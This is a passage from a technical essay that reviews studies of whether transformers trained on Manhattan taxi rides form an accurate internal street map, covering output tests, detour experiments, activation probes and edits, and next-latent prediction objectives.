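| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that every model is incoherent at every threshold ε. For the random-walk model, they cite the results at the two extremes. At ε = 0.1, recall is perfect but compression drops to 0.16, and at ε = 0.000001, compression is nearly perfect but recall drops to 0.11.

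At the second extreme, the model assigns many illegal turns a probability of at least one in a million, so at that threshold it accepts most continuations after most histories. It passes the compression test for the same reason as the uniform guesser in the column game, but the continuations it accepts no longer distinguish one place from another.

They don't discuss the intermediate setting, ε = 0.0001, which is much more favourable to the model. At this threshold the random-walk model scores 0.79 on compression with a recall of 0.97. The better compression score can't come from accepting everything, since the model still rejects nearly all the continuations it should reject. Lowering the threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the share of failed pairs from 54 to 21 per cent. It looks as though more than half of the failures at the usual threshold involve symbols that the model gives a probability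 of less than 1 per cent after the second history, but doesn't rule out. (The comparison is not exact, because the threshold also affects which histories and continuations the test samples.) Top-p acceptance with p = 0.999 gives similar results, with a compression score of 0.73 and perfect recall.

The top-k results deserve less weight because the rule accepts the same number of symbols at every intersection, while the number of legal exits varies. With k = 4, even a model with the true map would accept illegal symbols wherever fewer than four are legal, and with k = 1 it would reject a legal exit wherever there are two or more.

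The choice of rule hardly matters for the two models trained on shortest paths, since neither has a recall above 0.34 under any rule. It matters a great deal for the random-walk model, whose compression score ranges from 0.16 to 0.79 depending on the rule, while recall stays above 0.9. Even at the highest score, the model fails on about one pair in five, so it has not recovered the automaton in the strict sense. But whether it is "very far" from recovering it depends on ε.

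### Detours

Vafa and colleagues ran a detour test to see whether low scores matter in practice. Given an origin and a destination, a model generates a route one symbol at a time. Before each move, the researchers override its choice with a fixed probability, substituting another legal move. A random detour is a legal move picked at random, and an adversarial detour is the legal move that the model ranks lowest. The researchers allow a detour only if the taxi can still reach its destination within the 100-move limit. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

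| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
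| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The figures for 1 per cent detours are worse than they look. A typical held-out ride in the shortest-paths set has about 39 moves. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being a detour, the chance that a ride has none at all is

0.99³⁹ ≈ 0.68.

The shortest-paths model produced valid routes 66 to 69 per cent of the time, about what it would get if it succeeded on every ride without a detour and failed on nearly every ride with one. A single unexpected turn seems enough to make a route invalid. Zhong and colleagues got almost the same result, 69.2 per cent, from 1,000 rides with their retrained model.

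The random-walk model, by contrast, produced only valid routes at a detour rate of 10 per cent, even though nearly every ride of ordinary length includes at least one detour at that rate. It still performs well when half of its moves are overridden, but begins to fail at 75 per cent. Beckmann and colleagues repeated the adversarial version at that rate on 10,000 rides and got a somewhat better success rate, 63.6 per cent. Of their rides, 25.6 per cent included an illegal move and 10.7 per cent stopped in the wrong place.

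Vafa and colleagues point out that the model with the best test scores also handles detours best, and count this in favour of the tests. This is weak evidence, because there are only three models and their training data differ in how often taxis leave the best route. Random walks often turn away from the destination, so a detour resembles an ordinary ride in the random-walk model's training data, whereas a model trained on shortest paths has had almost no examples of a taxi off its best route. One would expect the same ranking whether a model's weakness lay in its map or in following the taxi along unfamiliar routes. The shortest-paths model is fragile in either case, since a system that worked out its route from an accurate map and position could plan a new one after a detour.

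MIT's news article *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes the experiment less precisely. It quotes Vafa as saying that "If we close just 1 percent of the possible streets", accuracy falls from nearly 100 per cent to 67, but the test changed about 1 per cent of the moves and left every street open. The 67 per cent figure is for the shortest-paths model. The article also states that detours made all the navigation models fail, although the random-walk model did well at every detour rate below 75 per cent.

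### Reconstructing a street map

The experiment's best-known result is a picture of a street map reconstructed from a model's routes. Vafa and colleagues sampled 6,400 routes from each model, between random origins and destinations, and fitted a map to them. A model with a false but consistent map would produce routes that are legal on that map but illegal in Manhattan, and they wanted to see what such a map would look like.

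1. Place all 4,580 intersections at their real locations, with no streets between them.
2. Take the next route and start at its origin.
3. Read the next direction. If the map already has a street that leaves the current intersection in that direction, follow it.
4. If it has none, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on this route and go to the next.
5. If there is room, and Manhattan really has such a street, add it.
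6. If Manhattan has no such street, add a false one. It can lead to any intersection within a maximum distance, and the algorithm picks the one from which the route can continue longest before it gets stuck or needs another false street.
7. When the directions run out, count the route as a failure unless it has arrived at its destination.

The researchers tried limits of four and eight exits, and of half a mile and one mile. Steps 5 and 6 favor the model by adding a real street wherever one fits and a false street only when a route can't continue without it. If every route were legal, the result would contain only real streets.

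The map reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contains hundreds of false streets. Some are labeled "north-west" but lead east, and many would need bridges to pass over other streets. The maps for the other two models look similar.

Some of the tangle comes from the method. If a route takes a street labelled "south" to an intersection that actually lies to the north, the map shows a line that heads south and then loops back. False streets also accumulate, because a single illegal move adds a street permanently, even if many other routes pass through the same intersection without that mistake. The random-walk model's map looks busier than the others partly because its routes are longer, as Vafa and colleagues note.

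False streets can also make the algorithm fail on valid routes. With the limits at four exits per intersection and half a mile, it failed on 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes, or 31 per cent, although only about 20 per cent were invalid. This must be because a false street can take up one of an intersection's four exits, leaving no room for a real street that a later route uses. With the loosest limits, the number of failures falls to 1,323.

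The choice of origins and destinations also affects the results. Pairs drawn at random are harder than those used in training, and the share of valid routes drops from over 95 per cent to between 65 and 80 per cent, depending on the model. Beckmann and colleagues put the median distance between random pairs at 32 moves, against 9 in the random-walk training data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which trains its own taxi models, later changed the evaluation so that map errors would be less likely to reflect the limits of long-range planning. Vafa and colleagues had already partly addressed this by drawing further maps from pairs that match the training data. Those maps also show false streets, but they use 50,000 routes instead of 6,400. If 4 per cent of those routes were invalid, there would be 2,000 faulty routes, more than the roughly 1,280 behind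 the original random-walk map. Because errors accumulate on the map as routes are added, it can look equally bad for a model that makes them much less often.

### A wrong map or a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model has the right map and only occasionally makes mistakes in writing out directions. As a control, they took valid routes and changed one direction at random in 20 per cent of them, to match the random-walk model's share of invalid routes. The map reconstructed from these routes is much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's map is. They conclude that the model's errors are not just transcription errors.

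The control supports that conclusion. If anything, it has too many bad turns, since Beckmann and colleagues found illegal moves in only 8.5 per cent of the random-walk model's rides on this task, and many of the other invalid rides never reached their destination. But transcription slips are only one kind of error that a model with an accurate map could make, and the reconstruction algorithm almost hides them.

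Suppose a legal route goes north from intersection A to its neighbour B and then continues for another 40 moves. The control changes "north" to "south-east", but A has no exit to the south-east. The algorithm searches for a nearby intersection from which the other 40 moves would be legal. B is always a candidate, because those moves were legal from B in the original route, and there will rarely be another. The algorithm therefore adds a false street from A to B, labelled "south-east", which is one block long and runs alongside the real one.

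Most corrupted routes should turn out this way. If the new label is equally likely to be any of the other seven directions, it will match another real exit only about one time in six, and even then the taxi is just a block or so off course.

The algorithm could also draw false streets for a model that has a perfect map but loses track of the taxi. Suppose the taxi is at A, but the model estimates that it is at C, eight blocks away, where a street leads south-east to D. The model outputs "south-east", which is illegal at A, and then continues with directions that are correct from D. The algorithm looks for an intersection from which those directions work, finds D within half a mile, and draws a false street from A to D that cuts across eight blocks. A few hundred such errors would produce long streets at impossible angles.

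The control rules out random relabelling, but it can't distinguish a wrong map from systematic errors in using a correct one. Doing so would require another control, a simulated driver that has the true street map but whose estimate of its position occasionally jumps to another intersection. If the map reconstructed from that driver's routes looked like the one reconstructed from the model's, the model's reconstruction would not be evidence that its underlying map is false.

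The test scores have the same limitation, because they also compare only the moves a model allows. Beckmann and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. They examine the random-walk model's activations instead and find an accurate map of Manhattan there.

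## What the taxi model represents internally

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk model's internal representations to find out whether it makes illegal turns because its map is wrong or because it loses track of the taxi's location. They concluded that the map is accurate but that the model sometimes loses track of the location. Their evidence for the map is strong. Their explanation of the failures works well for most illegal moves but accounts for less of the compression score.

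### Reading the position and changing it

The network has 48 layers. After each symbol of a ride, every layer passes on a list of 1,600 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions. For each intersection v, Beckmann and colleagues averaged these points over many visits, made by different routes and on the way to different destinations. The average, c_v, keeps what the visits have in common. Subtracting the average over all intersections, c̄, leaves a direction that stands for v:

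u_v = c_v − c̄.

The taxi's position on a new ride can be read by finding the intersection whose average activations are nearest to the current ones. At layer 18, this gives the right intersection 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 98.1 per cent for a trained linear probe. In a separate set of 6,000 rides, accuracy was at least 90 per cent for 99.6 per cent of the intersections, and 78 per cent for the worst one. Because the method uses no trained classifier, the readout itself can contribute little to finding the taxi.

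A linear readout of the averages, fitted to 80 per cent of the intersections, also predicts the latitude and longitude of the rest almost perfectly (R² = 0.988 for both). But the same readout explains about half the variation on an untrained network. This is probably because neighbouring intersections occur on many of the same rides, so their averages mix the same origins and destinations even when the weights are random. Beckmann and colleagues don't show that the model uses these coordinates, and the case for the map depends more on their other tests.

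One of these tests changes the position and checks whether the model's next move changes with it. Suppose intersections X and T are both one move from destination D, but the way to D is north from X and east from T. The researchers give the model a ride whose only move so far brings the taxi to X. They then replace the activations h at layer 11 with

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

and let the remaining layers run as usual. A model that takes its position from these directions should now go east, even though the moves it was given lead to X.

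In the 200 scenes used to choose the edit's strength, the edited model made the move that was right for T in 93.0 per cent of them. It did so in 8.0 per cent when the edit used the directions of random intersections, and the unedited model never did. The researchers then tested all 24,877 suitable scenes. For 94.0 per cent of the 4,202 intersections they could test, the edit redirected the next move in more than half of the scenes, and for 65.8 per cent it did so in every scene.

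In these easy scenes, the taxi has made one move and has one left. They show that the model uses the position directions, but they don't test how well it maintains them over a long ride.

### Evidence for the streets

A street map also has to show which intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues first passed each intersection's average through the model's output step to see which moves it would favour. At layer 31, this recovered the complete set of legal moves for 99.4 per cent of intersections.

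To find out whether the model also represents where those moves lead, they trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. The "north" probe uses the activations at the current intersection to predict the direction u_v of the intersection one move to the north, whether or not the taxi goes there. The researchers tested the probes only at intersections held out of training, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising a list of neighbours. The probes picked the right intersection out of 4,516 candidates 89.2 per cent of the time. With shuffled answers, accuracy was 0.03 per cent.

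A map with one link in ten wrong would be poor, but the probes probably cause some of the misses, because each is a single linear rule that has to work at places outside its training data. Another experiment uses no trained probes. It adds one intersection's direction to the activations, gives the model a move, and measures which intersection's direction grows most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3 per cent. In this experiment, the model's own computation moves the position along the street.

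The model chooses among the legal moves using the rough bearing of the destination rather than a planned route. Beckmann and colleagues found a two-dimensional plane in the activations, which they call a goal compass, where the angle gives this bearing with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the model reached only 23 per cent of destinations that were 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of its moves were still legal.

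### How the model loses its place

The model works out its current position mostly from its recent ones. On rides of about 30 moves, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from all earlier points, and the accuracy of the current reading fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Accuracy was 60.0 per cent when they kept only the most recent earlier position and 91.7 per cent when they kept the last six. A mistake can therefore carry over into later positions, but several correct positions can also correct it. On rides between random pairs of intersections, the reading was wrong at 1.5 per cent of steps, and about two thirds of these errors were corrected within five moves.

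The researchers' account of how a slip turns into an illegal move has three steps.

1. The position directions overlap. There are more than 4,500 of them in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and 244 dimensions hold 90 per cent of their variation. The nearest other direction is typically only about 48 degrees away. (Storing more features than there are dimensions, at the price of some overlap, is called superposition.) Activations that point towards one intersection therefore also point partly towards others.
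2. The position signal weakens. Its strength is how far the activations extend along the true intersection's direction, and this is lower on long rides that are still far from their destination.
3. A wrong intersection influences the move. When the true signal is weak, noise can make another intersection's direction comparatively strong. If that intersection has an exit that the true one lacks, the model may take it.

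The conditions in step 2 are very rare in training. Only 0.1 per cent of the points on training-type rides have at least 60 moves behind them and 20 still to go. On rides between random pairs, the share is 5.4 per cent, yet these points account for 57.4 per cent of the rides that end in an illegal move. An illegal move is thus about 24 times as likely at these points as elsewhere. Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, while keeping the moves the same, weakened the signal in 86.5 per cent of cases. The researchers don't know why the destination affects the signal, since it has no bearing on where the taxi is.

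They tested step 3 by causing the fault deliberately. In 400 healthy states late in long rides, they pushed the activations towards a wrong intersection that was already slightly active. At the strongest setting, the model's preferred move became illegal in 48 per cent of cases, and each of these moves would have been legal at the wrong intersection. Random pushes of the same size made the preferred move illegal in 12 per cent of cases, and pushes towards the true intersection never did.

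For 1,681 illegal moves that the model made unprompted, they read the position just before the mistake.

| State of the model just before the illegal move | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A wrong intersection is strongest, and its direction has little overlap with the true one | 28.7% |
| A wrong intersection is strongest, and its direction overlaps with the true one | 24.7% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but one of the next strongest allows the move | 23.9% |
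| A signal to stop the ride is active | 16.2% |
| Illegal moves had a total probability below 0.1%, and sampling happened to pick one | 6.0% |
| None of these | 0.5% |

The first two rows, just over half of the cases, fit the account well. The third is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers searched the 13 strongest intersections for one that allowed the move. A random intersection would allow it 32 per cent of the time. If the twelve wrong ones were random and independent, the chance of finding at least one would be

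1 − 0.68¹² ≈ 0.99,

so almost any illegal move would qualify. More telling is that the single strongest wrong intersection allowed the move in 55 per cent of these cases. That is well above 32 per cent, but it suggests that interference explains only some of them.

The stop-signal cases seem to involve a further fault. The activations as a whole are unusually large in these states, and reducing the excess made illegal moves less likely, whereas removing the stop signal barely helped. In every category, strengthening the representation of the true position or removing the noise around it also made illegal moves less likely.

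### Why intersections with the same exits lie close together

Directions tend to overlap more when their intersections have the same legal moves. For 61.0 per cent of intersections, the intersection with the nearest direction has exactly the same set of legal moves. By chance this would happen less than 10 per cent of the time, because even the most common set belongs to only 9.6 per cent of intersections. Geography matters much less to the overlap. Beckmann and colleagues call this pattern affordance packing, where an affordance is a move that an intersection allows.

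Next-token training gives a reason to expect a model to learn an intersection's exits before its exact location. Learning the exits can lower the training loss quickly, while learning the location lowers it more slowly. Two Manhattan intersections with the same exits are like positions 2 and 3 in the corridor, because a model can confuse them without immediately making worse predictions.

Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network on random walks and saw it learn in that order. After 3,000 of its 300,000 updates, the network predicted the complete set of legal moves correctly at 98 per cent of intersections, but the researchers could identify only 22 per cent of intersections from its internal activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy. By the end of training they could identify nearly all of them, and most of the grouping remained.

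The grouping also makes mistakes less harmful. If the model confuses the true intersection with one that has the same exits, its next move is still legal, and it may use the recent positions to correct the mistake before the exits differ. Until then, checking its next move would not reveal the error. The distinction test looks for this kind of error, but would miss it if it happened only late in long rides. Beckmann and colleagues regard the grouping as a safeguard that can coexist with a real map. Vafa and colleagues (2025) are more critical of a similar bias towards legal next moves in models that have to learn new tasks.

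### The compression test from the inside

Beckmann and colleagues read the taxi's position from the model at the end of each history in 146 compression pairs, before any continuation began. The position was correct for both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for a failed pair, that the model has placed the taxi at two different intersections.

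The trouble therefore starts after the two histories reach the shared intersection. In the experiment with fixed 12-move routes, where moving the destination away lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167, the readout still gave the correct intersection after both histories in 419 of 420 cases. But the continuations take the model into long, distant rides, on which its position signal weakens. About 28 per cent of 21,000 sampled continuations contained an illegal move. If noise produces an illegal move after one history but not the other, the pair fails.

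A correct readout from a probe can't rule out fragmentation. The position signal was already about 5 per cent weaker in the failing pairs than in the passing pairs. The model does fragment these states, but the readings make it unlikely that it does so by misplacing the taxi at the start.

The smaller network is also a real example of a high compression score without knowledge of the streets. After 200 updates it scored 0.404, although only 1.8 per cent of its rides between random pairs avoided illegal moves. It probably accepted much the same continuations after every history, like the uniform guesser in the column game. Its score fell to zero by 1,500 updates and later rose to 0.484 as the network learned to navigate.

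Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal in the large random-walk model to see how many failures come from that signal being weak. After every move, they worked out the taxi's true position from its moves and added that intersection's direction at layer 11.

| Test | Normal | With the position strengthened | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
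| Rides completed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement shows that a weak signal causes some of the failures on all three tests and most of the illegal moves on ordinary rides. But even with its true position supplied after every move, the model fails 31 per cent of compression pairs and 28 per cent of detour rides. A stronger edit, or one at several layers, might remove more of these failures. Some of the remaining compression failures may be unrelated to position, since lowering the acceptance threshold without any edit also raised the score considerably.

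Another network provides similar evidence. It is narrower than the large model and made six passes over the random walks instead of one. It loses its place about a third as often on rides between random pairs, and it completes 77.5 per cent of detour rides. If the compression score mainly measured how often a model loses its place, this network should have done better than the large model, but their scores are practically the same, at 0.523 and 0.524. The comparison isn't decisive, because the rides used to count these failures differ from those in the compression pairs. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Beckmann and colleagues' view that compression largely tracks such failures.

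### How much of the 2024 conclusion survives

Vafa and colleagues define recovery entirely by outputs, so the random-walk model still fails to recover the automaton, whatever it represents internally. The detour failures are also real, since having the right map internally doesn't help passengers if the model still routes them onto streets that don't exist.

The 2024 paper also interprets the impossible streets in the reconstructed map as a sign that the model's internal map of the city is incoherent. According to MIT's news article, the model gave its directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". This is very probably wrong for the random-walk model, which represents nearly every intersection separately, with the right exits and mostly the right connections between them. Many of its illegal moves would be legal at the place where it wrongly locates itself. A map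 reconstructed from its routes would show such moves as false streets.

The other two models are a different matter. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the current intersection | 19% | 21% | 100% |
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
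| Intersections where an edit redirects the next move in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Street connections recovered by the probes | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the full set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the goal compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

The models trained on shortest paths have a usable internal representation of direction but a poor one of the street map, which broadly agrees with the 2024 test scores. Their scores in the legal-moves row are too low because, like the 2024 tests, this measure penalizes a model for ruling out legal turns that shortest routes never take. This penalty doesn't explain the low scores for reading and editing positions.

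### Why one probe scored 91 per cent and another readout 19

The top row of the table seems to contradict the earlier results. Vafa and colleagues correctly read the current intersection from the shortest-paths model 91 per cent of the time, but Beckmann and colleagues did so only about 19 per cent of the time on the same released model.

The 2024 probe is a linear classifier trained on the last layer, so it can learn to weight whatever helps identify the intersection and ignore the rest. The 2026 readout instead compares the activations at layer 6 of 12 with each intersection's average, so every kind of variation affects the result. If the activations change more with the destination or the route than with the taxi's position, the nearest average will often belong to the wrong intersection, even though the activations encode the position.

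Beckmann and colleagues compared several readouts in a separate experiment on the shortest-paths model. One of them, whitening, rescales the activations to reduce the influence of the directions in which they vary most.

| Readout | Accuracy in reading position | Success in redirecting the next move |
|---|---|---|
| Trained linear probe | 92.3% | 20.5% |
| Whitened averages | 69.6% | 4.5% |
| Plain averages | 53.9% | 35.5% |
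| No edit | – | 2.5% |

The trained probe almost exactly reproduces the 2024 figure, so the choice of readout can explain a drop from about 92 to 54 per cent. The further drop from 54 to 19 per cent must have another cause, because both figures come from plain averages.

The test rides may explain part of the remainder. Both teams tested on held-out rides, but the 19 per cent is the baseline from the experiment that erases earlier positions, measured before any erasing. The random-walk model's results in that experiment match those for rides of 27 to 34 moves. If the shortest-paths figure also comes from rides of that length, it leaves out the first few moves, when the known origin makes the position easier to work out. The layer and the number of visits behind each average may also differ. Settling this would require a comparison on the same rides and at the same layer.

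The 91 per cent is thus good evidence that the shortest-paths model's activations contain the taxi's position, and the 19 per cent isn't evidence against this. The edits are more informative about whether the model uses that information. Over all the scenes in the test, changing the position raised the share of redirected moves from 3.8 to only 26.8 per cent, compared with more than 80 per cent for the random-walk model. The trained probe finds the position better than plain averages do, but its directions are worse at changing the model's next move.

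### The case against relying on internal evidence

Vafa and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the 2026 paper, which came out in September. Three of the five, including Vafa, had already explained in 2025 why they test behaviour instead of internal mechanisms. They argued that the mechanisms of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. They added that a standard probe can't determine which way of dividing histories into states a model uses if several are readable from its activations. Balogh and Jelasity, who also object to the threshold in the output tests, warn that probes can wrongly suggest a sound model.

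The edits largely answer the objection about use, because changing the position direction changes the random-walk model's route. The objection about new data is harder to dismiss, because Beckmann and colleagues' results support it. On rides like those in training, their readout recovers the taxi's position almost every time and the model follows real streets, but on long rides far from the destination, the same network with the same map turns onto streets that don't exist.

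## Taxi models trained to predict further ahead

The taxi models examined so far learned only by predicting the next token. Researchers have also trained models on the same rides to predict more than the next move. This training might teach them to treat two routes to the same intersection alike. The results are mixed. The best-supported gains are in handling detours and representing streets, and the compression score changed little.

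### Why a transformer need not summarise the ride

A recurrent network carries only a fixed-size list of numbers from one symbol to the next, so that list must hold everything about the history that later predictions require. A transformer keeps the activations from every earlier symbol, and its attention layers can use any of them for each prediction. Because the taxi's earlier moves remain available, training puts no direct pressure on the transformer to combine them into one summary.

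If such a summary exists, it might be in the final vector, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-symbol probabilities. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, call a vector a belief state if it is enough to generate the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities. They prove that a perfect next-token predictor's final vector need not be a belief state. In the corridor, positions 2 and 3 have the same best next-move prediction, so a perfect predictor could have the same final vector at both. Its later predictions would still be right, because it still has access to the whole walk.

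The missing information may be elsewhere in the network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found belief states in transformers trained only on next-token prediction, and suggested that the information can be spread over several layers.

### Predicting several moves at once

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict the next several symbols from the same point in the sequence. It is common in large language models, partly because it speeds up text generation. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with it.

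In the corridor, this objective quickly separates positions 2 and 3. If the walker picks evenly among legal moves, the second move from position 2 is R with probability

1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

whereas from position 3 it is R with probability 1/4. A model that merges the two positions now has a higher training loss even on walks that end before they reach a wall.

But these models predict each later symbol separately, so they can miss a difference between two histories. Suppose that LL and RR are equally likely after one history, and LR and RL are equally likely after another. In both cases, L and R are equally likely for the first move and for the second. A model could therefore merge the histories without predicting either move less accurately, although they have no two-move continuation in common. Hu and colleagues prove that multi-token prediction doesn't guarantee a belief state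 either.

*Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) introduced joint multi-token prediction, in which the model is given the symbols in between when it predicts a later one. The model therefore learns the probabilities of whole strings. This yields a belief state if the strings are long enough for their probabilities to determine the probabilities of everything that follows. In a corridor with a hundred positions, the strings would need to be 50 moves long to tell positions 50 and 51 apart.

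### Next-latent prediction

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, first posted in November 2025, Teoh and colleagues train the model to predict its own next final vector as well as the next symbol. Let h_t be the final vector after t symbols and x_{t+1} the symbol that comes next. A small second network f, the latent dynamics model, takes these two and predicts the following vector:

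ĥ_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1}).

The training loss has three parts:

loss = next-token loss + a × distance(ĥ_{t+1}, h_{t+1}) + b × divergence(ĥ_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).

The distance measures how far the predicted vector is from the actual one. The divergence compares the next-symbol probabilities that the two vectors produce. For the taxi rides, Teoh and colleagues set a to 1 and b to 0.1, and applied f up to eight times in succession, supplying the true move each time. They discard f after training, so the transformer's architecture and the way it generates routes are unchanged.

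The dynamics model has no access to the earlier symbols, so h_t must contain everything it needs. If a transformer gave positions 2 and 3 the same final vector, the dynamics model could not predict the result of the move R correctly in both cases. It would have to produce a vector for position 3 in one case and for position 4 in the other, and these must differ because R is legal at position 3 but not at position 4.

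The paper's theorem has two conditions:

- Next-token consistency: h_t gives the right probabilities for the next symbol.
- Transition consistency: f gives the right h_{t+1} from h_t and x_{t+1}.

If both conditions hold exactly, h_t is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence. The last vector before the final symbol only has to predict that symbol, which it does by the first condition. If h_{t+1} is a belief state, then h_t is too, because from h_t we can draw the next symbol with the right probabilities, use f to compute h_{t+1}, and generate everything else from there. The argument repeats back to the start. The proof holds even if f predicts only one step ahead, and the eight-step version just gives the network more to learn from.

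### What the theorem leaves open

A belief state must contain enough information to predict the future, but it can also contain information irrelevant to that prediction. For example, a complete copy of the history meets both conditions, because it determines the probabilities of the next symbol and the dynamics model can update it by appending that symbol. Each history then has its own vector, even when two histories have the same future. The theorem therefore rules out giving the same vector to histories with different futures, but it doesn't require a model to merge histories whose futures are the same.

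The taxi models have room for such a copy. Recording a ride of 100 moves, each in one of eight directions, takes 300 bits, plus about 26 for the origin and destination. The final vector has 384 numbers, which hold 6,144 bits at 16 bits each. A shorter summary might be easier for a small dynamics model to update, but the loss has no term that penalises extra detail. Training also treats h_{t+1} as a fixed target, so if h_{t+1} contains an irrelevant detail of the route, including that detail in h_t can lower the loss.

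The theorem also has little direct bearing on test scores. Threshold effects aside, a model that met the first condition after every history would already pass both tests whatever its vectors looked like, so any benefit to the scores must come from how imperfect networks learn.

Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence of a compact state than the theorem does. The task was to track a series of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible states. Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 12 symbols, then ran its dynamics model alone on sequences of 36. Accuracy stayed above 95 per cent, although the transformer failed on sequences longer than 12. If the state were an ever-growing copy of the history, the dynamics model would probably have failed at three times the training length.

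### Taxi scores after six passes

Teoh and colleagues trained four models on the random-walk rides, one for each objective. All had 48 layers and final vectors of 384 numbers, and three predicted further ahead, up to eight moves beyond the next one. The researchers made six passes through the data instead of the single pass in the 2024 study, because performance was still improving after the first.

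| Training objective | Valid routes | Compression score | Effective rank | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 97.1% | 0.32 | 215.8 | 87% |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

Next-latent prediction is best or tied for best in every column. Multi-token prediction cuts the share of failed detour rides from 15 to 5 per cent without changing the compression score. Joint multi-token prediction halves the compression score but still handles detours slightly better than the next-token model. When the training data is held fixed, as it was not in the 2024 study, the compression score is a poor guide to how well a model handles detours.

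The paper doesn't explain the low score for joint prediction. One possible reason is that the extra objective makes next-move probabilities slightly less accurate, as it did with token probabilities in the paper's experiments on children's stories. Small errors in probability are enough to make a model fail many compression pairs.

Effective rank measures roughly how many dimensions the final vectors spread over. Teoh and colleagues take a low value as a sign of a compact world model, since the street map is small. But multi-token prediction reduced the rank by almost two thirds without improving compression. The vectors for two routes to the same place can differ even when all the vectors lie in few dimensions.

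### Whether the gain is reliable

The scores in the table aren't comparable with the 2024 scores, because Teoh and colleagues tested only pairs of intersections at most 50 moves apart. Compression scores fall steeply as the destination gets further away, so this limit makes the test easier. Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on two of the released models, which are the same size and had the same amount of training.

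| Measurement | Next-token | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score | 0.523 | 0.556 |
| Valid routes with 75% adversarial detours | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Rides between random pairs without an illegal move | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Street connections recovered by the probes | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Steps at which the position reading is wrong | 0.56% | 0.24% |
| Wrong readings corrected within five moves | 91.2% | 77.4% |

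Next-latent training still does better on compression, but its lead has shrunk from 0.06 to 0.033. If each score came from about 1,900 pairs, as in the experiment where Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal, the remaining gap would be about two standard errors.

That calculation accounts only for chance in which pairs the test draws. Two training runs with the same objective can also end up with different scores. The network that Beckmann and colleagues trained from scratch has the same architecture and objective as the released next-token model, but its final score of 0.484 is 0.039 lower. That difference is larger than the supposed effect of the objective, though it isn't all chance, because the network had only three quarters as many updates. Settling whether next-latent prediction improves compression at all would require several training runs with each objective.

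The lead on detours has also shrunk, from ten points to one. These detours are adversarial and the destinations can be further away, so the earlier lead may be real but limited to easier rides.

The improvement in the street probes is more convincing. It is also expected, because predicting the next vector requires information about where a move leads. The next-latent model misplaces the taxi less than half as often as the other model, but it corrects a smaller share of its mistakes. For both models, mistakes that last more than five moves occur at about 0.05 per cent of steps (the product of the last two rows). This may be why the better representation of streets has so little effect on the routes.

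Longer training raises the compression score, at least for a network of this size. In the run by Beckmann and colleagues that ended at 0.484, the score was 0.081 after 10,000 updates and 0.329 after 45,000 (roughly two thirds of one pass). But after six passes, the released next-token model only matches the much wider 2024 network, so most of the apparent rise from about 0.5 to 0.65 seems to come from the easier test.

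### The pull of a shared future

Zhong and colleagues (April 2026) give a theoretical reason why multi-token prediction might merge histories. When the same symbol comes k steps after two different histories, training the model to predict that symbol pushes its internal vectors for the two histories in similar directions, even if their next symbols differ. Next-token prediction has this effect mainly when the next symbol is the same. The derivation treats the network as approximately linear during training and assumes that the added layers preserve the direction of the push, so the result is only a tendency.

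The same effect can teach a model moves that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues show this with a tiny linear model and two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. Trained to predict one step ahead, the model learns only the moves it has seen. When it also has to predict two steps ahead, it strengthens the move from A to D because D leads to E just as C does, even though A is never followed by D in the data.

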